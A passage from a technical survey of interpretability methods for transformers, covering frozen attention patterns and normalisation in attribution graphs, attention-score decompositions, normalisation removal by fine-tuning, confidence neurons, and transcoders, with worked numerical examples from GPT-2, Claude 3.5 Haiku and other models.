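Freezing the other two heads in the same layer changes little, provided both are frozen together. Their patterns share a frequency but have coefficients of opposite sign (0.27 and −0.26), and they copy nearly the same content. When one puts weight A on the first number, the other puts about 1 − A on it, so together they output about f(a) + f(b) whatever A is. If only one were frozen, the changes in the other's output would no longer be cancelled. Nanda and colleagues think these heads simply amplify the embeddings, perhaps because the training procedure penalised large weights, which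 kept the embeddings small.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied freezing to two much larger models, an 18-layer language model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. Most nodes in a graph are features, the units of a transcoder that has replaced the MLP layers. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular name.

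An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

edge = (activation of s) × (sum over all linear paths from s to t)

The paths run through skip connections and the OV circuits of heads. To compute the sum, the researchers take the derivative of t's input with respect to s while treating attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. The edges into a feature then sum exactly to its input, apart from constant terms. Without freezing, one feature's effect would depend on which others were active, and the contributions would not add up this way.

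The frozen model, with corrections for the transcoder's errors, matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

The graph for their main example may be incomplete. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the matching letters, but almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

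Freezing attention patterns is still standard practice. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it to trace circuits in diffusion transformers, which are common in image generators, and Barez and colleagues describe it as part of circuit tracing in their November 2026 survey.

### What the graphs leave out, and how often

Ameisen and colleagues' graphs account for the information that moves between positions but not for why the model moved it, a limitation the paper discusses at length. An edge also adds up the contributions of all heads, so it doesn't show which heads were involved.

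They report that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" in "many cases", but they give no percentage. Readers cannot estimate one from the published examples, because the researchers focused on prompts where attention was not central.

Ameisen and colleagues describe two failures. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model read from that token rather than any other. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result could count as a step backwards, because Elhage and colleagues had already explained the same behaviour in a two-layer model.

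The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B and to a feature that is active after "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that are active on correct answers. They showed by intervention that these features matter, but could only guess how attention heads use them.

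### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover both omissions. To explain where a head attends, they used the fact that a score, before the softmax, is a product of two streams. If the stream at the reading position is a sum of features q_m and the stream at the other position is a sum of features k_n, then

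score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n q_mᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) k_n / √64

with further terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. The √64 again assumes heads with 64 entries. Each term belongs to one pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The analyst sorts them by size and reads the top of the list.

The list can be long. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for a single score in a single head.

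To find which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues calculate a loading for each head:

loading = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) A(p_t, p_s)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features, v_s and v_t are their vectors, and p_s and p_t are their positions. This works only if the edge crosses a single layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information has 13 routes through each attention layer, counting the skip connection, so an edge that crosses ten layers has 13¹⁰ possible paths, or about 138 billion.

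The researchers therefore switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the residual stream at every layer as a sum of a few features. Every edge then runs between neighbouring layers. However, the effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only close to the prompt. The researchers had also tried two methods that model the output of attention layers, but the errors accumulated across layers until they dominated the graphs.

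### Aunt Sally, antonyms and multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues used this method to revisit prompts that the older graphs couldn't explain, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the name "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combine a general bias toward names with a more specific bias toward names of aunts and uncles. "Sally" has the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name because other heads had already copied information to it from the first "Aunt". Those heads match a "first name" feature on the query side with a "title preceding name" feature on the key side.

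To test this account, the researchers selected the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads begin attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, a form of self-repair. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect. The frozen run served as an experimental control that isolates what the selected heads do, while the free run shows how the whole model responds. An analyst who reported only the frozen result would underestimate how many heads can support the behaviour.

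A variation of the prompt shows that one attention score can have several causes. After "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query feature for "Mary" pairs with a key feature for the token after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features pair with each other. Pairs that mix the two kinds of feature add little to the score, so the head makes at least two independent matches at once.

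The antonym prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (large). The earlier graph showed that features for "small" feed features for "large", but it did not explain the reversal. The new analysis traced these edges to a limited set of heads, whose attention scores depend on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

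In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context requires choosing one. The researchers confirmed this by removing the "correct answer" feature from the tokens of option B and adding it to those of A or C, which shifted the model's answer. How the model recognises 1945 as correct remains largely unknown, because error nodes, the parts of the stream that the features don't capture, hide most of the earlier steps.

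### When only the heads differ

Another of their examples may be the clearest case against freezing attention patterns. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the deciding features receive strong input from "banana", and the source features do not explain why the answers differ. The difference lies in which heads carry the edge, since one group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not.

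Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one where these heads form their queries. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads respond to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the stated one.

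These interventions are good evidence that the feature pairs matter on these prompts. But they cover only a handful of prompts, and the researchers warn that a head may have other roles on other prompts.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same model, supports that warning. It examined individual heads over a wide range of text. One head, known for tracking the width of lines, also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Correctly explaining individual attention scores was therefore not enough to find the rule the head follows.

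Another head in that study tends to attend to the item that doesn't belong in a set. It was tested on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them did not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city rather than to any of the country's own. Its behaviour on ordinary text was harder to interpret. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The tokens alone would not have revealed that an earlier head had written Zambian features to the position of that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

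### Replacing the attention layer

Researchers can train a substitute that is easier to analyse than the original heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts at Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*. Their attention replacement layer had many more heads than the original and a penalty that kept each one simple. Some heads learned recognisable tasks, such as induction, but the results were messy and the layer was hard to train, so the researchers moved on to narrower experiments.

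The features of a multi-token transcoder move information between positions using weighted mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. Researchers trained one with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, two to four times as many features usually had to be active for the same accuracy. This suggests that the model spreads some behaviours over several heads. If so, studying one head at a time would reveal only part of each of those behaviours. But the method can't explain the attention patterns themselves, because it takes them from the original model.

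They also tried to reproduce the patterns directly from matched pairs of query and key features. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. With the simplest kind of feature, they couldn't match the original patterns closely without using too many features at once.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced another substitute, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). It has many small heads that each write in a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. Replacing every layer of a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and transcoders recovered an induction circuit, though the model was too limited to show much else.

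The full version of this idea dates to February 2026, according to the project page for *Llamascopium*, software from the OpenMOSS research team at Fudan University. The team calls a network with both substitutes a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Users can see which features and pairs of features contributed most to each attention unit attending from one position to another.

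Using Lorsa is more systematic than adding feature pairs to a frozen graph, because the attention units are nodes in the graph. However, Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, so its units could attend to the right token for a different reason than the original heads. An analyst would have to perturb both models to check whether the reasons match. Luger and colleagues also point out that the new QK circuits are no simpler than the old ones, and that a behaviour that copies many kinds of content gets split into many units.

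*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further to remove most of its attention. After this training, accounting for 90 percent of the attribution along an edge in GPT-2 took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

### Tracing signals in the original model

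In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from one head that attends from one token to another and look for what caused that attention. Their method, ACC++, does this without substitutes.

1. Split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, using a singular value decomposition. The score is a sum over these pairs.
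2. Treat what each earlier component writes in each direction as a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the strongest candidates one at a time, recomputing the weight, until it falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the cause.
5. Repeat for the heads that sent those signals.

An older version judged signals by a linear stand-in for the softmax and selected many irrelevant ones. The new criterion shrank the graphs considerably on prompts like the one about Mary and John. The table's last column gives the share of signals for which a language model could write a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text.

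| Model | Edges, older version | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

In GPT-2 small, the same late head copies the answer whether it is the first or second name, but it receives different signals in each case. If the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. If it is the first name, the late head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An analyst who froze the attention patterns would see one head doing the same job in both cases.

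ACC++ also has limitations. It doesn't trace what led an MLP layer to produce a signal, and it sets its threshold by a rule of thumb. The share of interpretable signals is lowest in the largest of the three models.

### Competition between positions

The attention a position gets depends on the scores of all positions, because the softmax normalizes across them. For example, suppose a head gives names a score of 6, pronouns 3 and everything else 0. In a three-token text with a name, a pronoun and one other word, the pronoun receives 5 percent of the attention. Replacing the name with another ordinary word raises this to 91 percent, although the pronoun's score is still 3. The head attends mostly to a name if there is one and otherwise to a pronoun, but the feature pairs behind the pronoun's score are identical in both texts.

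Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores rather than patterns. It produces negative contributions, including at competing positions, but an analyst has to find the important ones by hand. Luger and colleagues, who also studied one pair of tokens at a time, write that any logic based on such competition "would be invisible to us". They don't know how often heads use such logic.

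A partial remedy follows from the softmax formula:

ln(A(i, j) / A(i, k)) = score(i, j) − score(i, k)

An analyst can explain why a head preferred one position to another by splitting the difference between their attention scores exactly into contributions from feature pairs. Taking the difference cancels contributions that raise both scores equally, which may be large but don't affect the preference. The analyst still has to choose which position to compare against, and a long text has thousands.

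ACC++ accounts for all competing positions when it recomputes the attention weight. But it starts from attention that occurred, so it doesn't explain why a head failed to attend to a position where an analyst expected it to. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), an earlier study that traced only positive contributions, noted that negative ones help determine when a head does not fire. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found that this kind of suppression is common in GPT-2 small. As early as the first layer, over a third of the features described by simple two-token rules had at least one distractor, a token that inhibits the expected response.

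The same study found heads whose output depends on how often something appears. The softmax can produce this effect even when no score changes. If a head scores both a word and one rival token at 0, a single copy of the word receives 50 percent of the attention, three copies together receive 75 percent, and nine receive 90 percent. A list of feature pairs for a single position would not reveal this difference.

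## Freezing or removing normalisation

Attribution graphs freeze both the attention patterns and the number by which normalisation divides the residual stream. There is only one such number per position, but freezing it may not be harmless, because every component that writes to the stream can change it and it rescales everything that the next component reads.

### Why folding fails for the division

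An analyst can fold the gain and the constants into the next matrix, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) sets out when the subtraction of the average can be folded in too. No matrix can replace the remaining step, division by the standard deviation, because doubling the input doubles a matrix's output but leaves the normalised output unchanged. The same problem arises with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average but still divides by the root mean square of the entries. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm.

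Analysts hold the normalisation denominator constant in two ways. They can record it on one run and reuse it, as they do with attention patterns, or they can use one average value for all inputs. Using an average makes normalisation linear everywhere but changes the network's output on almost every input.

For example, suppose the stream is (3, −3), the sum of (4, −4) from one component and (−1, 1) from another. Its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so the normalised stream is (1, −1).

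| Component removed | Remaining stream | New standard deviation | New normalised stream | True fall in first entry | Frozen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −4) | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 2 | 4/3 = 1.33 |
| (−1, 1) | (4, −4) | 4 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1/3 = −0.33 |

The frozen estimates add up to 1, which is the first entry of the normalised stream. The true effects add up to 2. Freezing therefore divides the output correctly among the components but doesn't predict what happens when one of them is removed. The example is extreme because a stream with two entries can only normalise to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), unless both entries are equal.

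The general formula shows what freezing leaves out. Let r be the stream after subtracting the average, c the component's share of it and σ the standard deviation. The true effect of c on the normalised stream is

r/σ(r) − (r − c)/σ(r − c) = c/σ(r) + (r − c) × (1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c))

The first term on the right is the frozen estimate. The second term is the effect of rescaling everything the other components wrote. In the first row of the table, the second term is −1 × (1/3 − 1) = 0.67, which is the amount missing from the frozen estimate.

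### The error in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into contributions from the components that write to the residual stream. The analyst divides each component's output by the scale recorded at the final normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding. Apart from constants, the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

Researchers also read a contribution as the component's direct effect, which is the change in the logit from removing the component's output from the final stream while keeping all other outputs the same. To get the exact direct effect, an analyst has to recompute the denominator after removing the output.

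Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the frozen estimate with the true effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. On average, the estimate was off by 49 percent of the average size of the true effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent.

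Freezing the normalisation scale can cause a large error even if a single head barely changes the scale, because the rescaling applies to the whole residual stream. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and everything else contributes 20. If removing the head lowers the standard deviation by 1 percent, everything else then contributes about 20.2. The logit falls by only 0.3, from 20.5 to about 20.2, so the frozen estimate of 0.5 is two thirds too high.

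Two choices in the measurement may have made the error larger. Subtracting a head's whole output is a zero ablation, which also removes any constant the head adds. The measurement also uses single logits, so it can include a shift shared by all tokens, which the softmax would cancel. The error could be quite different for the difference between two logits, such as those for "John" and "Mary".

For a single component, there is little reason to accept the error from freezing, because computing the exact direct effect takes only one more normalisation and one more multiplication by the unembedding. But exact effects don't add up to the logit, so an analyst who needs a complete breakdown still has to freeze the normalisation. Freezing is also a useful experimental control. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, repeats its ablations in GPT-2 small with frozen denominators to separate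 rescaling from other kinds of self-repair.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons have most of their effect through the normalisation denominator. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. Training usually penalises large weights, so these should have shrunk if they had no effect.

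Because of the unembedding, about a dozen directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. The ranking of the tokens stays almost the same, but the model becomes less confident.

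Suppose the logits for "John" and "Mary" are 4 and 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model gives "John" a probability of 88 percent. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation in the normalisation denominator, the logits become 2 and 1 and the probability falls to 73 percent. If the denominator were frozen, the neuron would appear to have no effect.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated one neuron at a time and recorded the average absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with normalisation working as usual, to measure the total effect, and once with the denominator fixed at its original value, to measure the direct effect. The two effects didn't differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some of those cases the direct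 effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The share of the effect that passes through normalisation varies between models, so an analyst can't assume that a share measured in one model family holds in another. It was about 80 percent for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40 percent for those of Pythia and Gemma. Part of the reason may be dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A small Pythia model trained with dropout had more directions that hardly affect the logits than an otherwise identical model trained without it.

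Entropy neurons can make a model's predictions less confident when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. During the copy, induction heads make the next token easy to predict, and the activity of most of the six entropy neurons changed noticeably. When the researchers kept the most influential neuron's activity from rising above its average on the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70 percent. On naturally occurring repetitions, it fell by up to 20 percent.

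The neuron acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting spike in loss.

The researchers also forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token. This cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, so the head helps activate this neuron, which limits the model's confidence in the copied token. An attribution graph with frozen denominators could show that the head promotes the copied token, but it would leave out most of the reduction in confidence.

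### Removing the layers by fine-tuning

If normalisation makes a model hard to analyse, researchers can study a model without it. They often train small transformers without normalisation from the start. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) calls this standard practice and reports that the main patterns it found persisted in models trained with RMSNorm, although the differences between architectures became smaller. Large models are much harder to train without normalisation, so researchers have instead removed it after training.

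Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first removed the normalisation from GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of the residual stream is similar on most inputs, except at the first token and at markers that separate texts, so a constant should be a reasonable substitute. Replacing every denominator at once broke the model beyond repair, with losses that stayed far above 20, but replacing them gradually during fine-tuning worked. The final loss was about 0.03 higher on web text and 0.05 higher on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, than in a model fine-tuned the same way with its normalisation intact. Heimersheim roughly estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would also raise the loss by 0.05.

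Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the XL version with 1.5 billion parameters.

1. Replace the standard deviation before the first MLP layer with its current average, and fine-tune for two to four steps of about half a million tokens each. Continue with the next MLP layer until all are done.
2. Do the same for the normalisation of the queries' and keys' inputs, and then for that of the values' inputs. The second of these is the most fragile.
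3. Replace the denominator before the unembedding, and continue fine-tuning.

GPT-2 small goes through 37 such replacements and GPT-2 XL through 145. Throughout, an extra penalty discourages the standard deviation at the end of the model from varying between tokens. An earlier version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models.

To separate the effects of removing normalisation from those of fine-tuning, the researchers also fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact. The first four columns of numbers below are for OpenWebText, the text used for fine-tuning. The last column is for The Pile, excluding texts that contain tokens absent from OpenWebText.

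| Model | Original loss | Fine-tuned, with normalisation | Fine-tuned, without | Cost of removal | Cost on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

All four models without normalisation have a lower loss on OpenWebText than the originals, so without the control, removing normalisation would seem to improve the models. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap to the control, so normalisation seems to give these models a small but lasting advantage.

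Two later studies reached similar results with other methods. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, gradually removed the selected normalisation steps together. Each step output a mixture of the normalised stream and the unnormalised stream multiplied by a constant, and the normalised share fell smoothly from one to zero. In GPT-2, this worked about as well as removing the steps one at a time. They also used the method while training small models with RMSNorm, gated MLPs and rotary position embeddings, all common in newer designs. Excluding one failed run, models with 1 to 30 million parameters ended with a loss 0.8 to 1.8 percent higher than that of their counterparts with normalisation.

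The other study, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), removed all 25 normalisation steps from a model the size of GPT-2 small, and loss rose by only 0.0087. That model already differed from GPT-2 small in its attention and activation functions. The rise is also measured from the model's loss before 5,000 further training steps, so it may understate the effect of removing normalisation. Measured the same way, the loss of Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 small fell by 0.02.

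### What became exact and what did not

In the models without normalisation, the direct path from any component's output to the logits is linear, so the error of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small fell to exactly zero. The error was 58 percent in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Removing normalisation didn't make attribution patching more accurate. This method estimates how the output would change if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the output, which is much faster than making each replacement. Interpretability researchers had blamed normalisation for much of the method's inaccuracy. Baroni and colleagues compared estimates with real replacements on 480 prompts like the one about Mary and John, using the residual stream before each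 layer of GPT-2 small, and found that the errors were about the same with and without normalisation.

This makes sense because direct logit attribution only involves the final normalisation and the unembedding, while attribution patching also involves every later softmax and activation function, which are still nonlinear. Removing normalisation is therefore very useful for studying direct effects on the logits, but it doesn't make the rest of the network easy to approximate.

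### How the models changed

GPT-2 medium became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first gap figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020.) GPT-2 XL changed much less. Its gap rose from 0.022 to 0.025, and its entropy was 2.38, slightly above the control's 2.36.

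Part of the explanation is that the confidence neurons no longer affect confidence. In the original GPT-2 medium, mean-ablating the top three lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the model without normalisation, ablating them changed neither. This follows almost directly from the algebra, since a vector that the unembedding maps to zero can't affect the logits by a linear path. The neurons' weights still looked the same, with large outputs in directions that hardly affect the logits, so an analyst who identified them from the weights alone would have wrongly concluded that they still regulate confidence.

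These neurons are only part of the explanation, however. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the control version of GPT-2 small, its entropy fell to that of the model without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

Kanavalau and colleagues describe a second cause. With a final normalisation, doubling the last stream leaves the logits unchanged, so training can't lower the loss that way. Without it, doubling the stream doubles the logits. If two logits are 2 and 0, the loss is 0.13 when the higher one is right and 2.13 when it is wrong. Doubling changes these losses to 0.02 and 4.02. A larger stream therefore lowers the loss whenever the model's top choice is right, but it also raises the loss on mistakes. In small models without a final normalisation, the logits grew rapidly during training unless the researchers added a penalty that tied the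 stream to a fixed size.

The treatment of the first token also changed. In the original GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's stream vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the version without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500, like that of other tokens. The share of heads in which the first token receives at least 30 percent of the attention fell from 55 to 45 percent. The extra penalty encourages equal lengths, but the same change in vector length occurred in runs without it.

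GPT-2 XL shows the largest failure. Without normalisation, its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three texts out of about 10,000 caused the high average. Each contained a token or combination of tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, such as a tab directly after a line break. The loss first rose above 50 at such a token, then reached hundreds of thousands or millions later in the same text. Normalisation would have scaled down an oversized residual stream at every layer, but dividing by a constant does not correct for its size.

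This failure can be avoided. Kanavalau and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL without any normalisation had an average loss of 2.65 on The Pile, or 2.53 with only the final normalisation kept. They still consider it an open question how well such models handle extreme activations and unfamiliar text.

### Does normalisation matter little, or is it a different model?

Heimersheim argued that because a model can do without normalisation so easily, freezing it "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Baroni and colleagues also concluded that normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The small rise in loss supports this, as do the independent results of Kanavalau and colleagues and of Somani. Removing normalisation also left much of the models' internal structure intact. In GPT-2 small, for example, patching experiments on the Mary-and-John prompts gave very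 similar results in the original model, the control and the model without normalisation.

The original GPT-2 small stops working if all its normalisation denominators are made constant. Making it work again took fine-tuning on about 160 million tokens, and the XL version needed about 410 million. The fine-tuning also trained the models to keep their scale steady, so they can have a low loss without normalisation even if the originals depended on it. Heimersheim acknowledged that nobody knew whether findings from the new model would transfer to the original. Somani likewise says that circuits checked by a computer proof apply to "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model".

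The second reading fits the evidence better. These experiments show that a transformer of up to 1.5 billion parameters can predict text almost as well without normalisation. This is compatible with the original model using normalisation, and the confidence neurons are direct evidence that it does. Average loss is a poor measure of this use, since ablating those neurons changed the entropy about thirty times as much as the loss.

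How much freezing or removing normalisation matters depends on the question. The final normalisation rescales all logits together, so freezing it is fairly safe for explaining why the model ranks "John" above "Mary" on a given prompt. It is unsafe for explaining how confident or well calibrated the model is, or how it handles unusual tokens. An analyst can still look for a mechanism in a model without normalisation, where the calculations are simpler. The next step is to repeat the key interventions in the original model with its normalisation working.

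### Normalisation in newer architectures

Normalising a layer's output, as the OLMo models do, complicates folding and can also cause large errors when adding up what each component writes to the residual stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) added up what every head, every MLP layer and the embedding in OLMo-3-7B wrote along a direction associated with refusing requests. The total should have matched the stream's value along that direction, but it was 3.05 times too large because the calculation had skipped the normalisation of each layer's output.

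Multiplying each contribution by the gain and dividing it by the scale recorded at that token brought the ratio to 0.9999. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.0008 for Llama-3.1, which normalises only the inputs to its layers, so it needs no such correction. The study's main causal test in OLMo-3 replaced activations directly, so the mistake didn't affect it. Checking that the contributions add up to the total is easy and would catch this error in any model.

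Even when the heads' attributions sum to the correct total, they don't predict the effect of removing a head. In OLMo-3, the heads in a layer share a normalisation denominator. If two heads write the same vector v and the others write nothing, the layer normalises 2v, which gives the same output as normalising v. The corrected attribution gives each of the two heads half the credit, but removing either one leaves the layer's output unchanged.

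*QK-Normed MLA* (2026) recommends normalising queries and keys to keep attention scores from growing too large. This gives an analyst who splits a score into pairs of features two more denominators to hold constant. A feature could then affect attention without matching anything in the keys, by increasing the query's norm and so shrinking the contributions of all other features. Such a feature would be the attention layer's equivalent of a confidence neuron, and a list of feature pairs with frozen denominators would miss its effect.

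## Replacing MLP layers with transcoders

Once an analyst freezes the attention patterns and normalisation, the MLP layers are the only nonlinear steps left. Freezing them too would leave thousands of neurons per layer to explain, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs therefore replace the MLP layers with transcoders. Freezing keeps the original weights, but a transcoder has its own, so it can produce the right output through steps that the original network doesn't take.

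### Training a substitute for one layer

A transcoder is itself an MLP layer, but much wider than the one it replaces. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it this form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the original MLP layer, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in W_enc, its encoder, determines what it responds to. Its column in W_dec, its decoder, is the vector it writes. Training minimises

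loss = ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is small when the transcoder's output is close to the MLP layer's. The second penalizes feature activations, so that only a few features are active on any token. Neither term refers to the original layer's neurons or weights.

Transcoders make connections between layers easy to read. Leaving normalisation aside, a feature s adds

z_s × (decoder of s · encoder of t)

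to the input of a later feature t at the same token. The factor in brackets is the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar product to find which tokens activate a feature in GPT-2 small, without looking at any example text. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for mainly Polish surnames.

They also trained transcoders for two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. To test a transcoder, they replaced a single MLP layer with it and measured how much the model's loss rose. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. When the researchers rated features without knowing which method had produced them, they saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

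### Features that write to several layers

A feature in a per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder for each. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the true MLP output,

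a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The vector d_i(ℓ) joins all the decoders of feature i end to end, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features.

This design is useful because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merges them into features in layer 1. The average path from input to output shrinks from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

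Ameisen and colleagues point out that the shorter, cross-layer graph can give the wrong mechanism. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so it gives the wrong mechanism if the reinforcement also happens in the original model.

### Running the replacement model

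A replacement model swaps all the MLP layers at once.

1. Embed the tokens and run the attention layers as usual, without freezing anything.
2. At each layer, compute the transcoder's features from the current residual stream.
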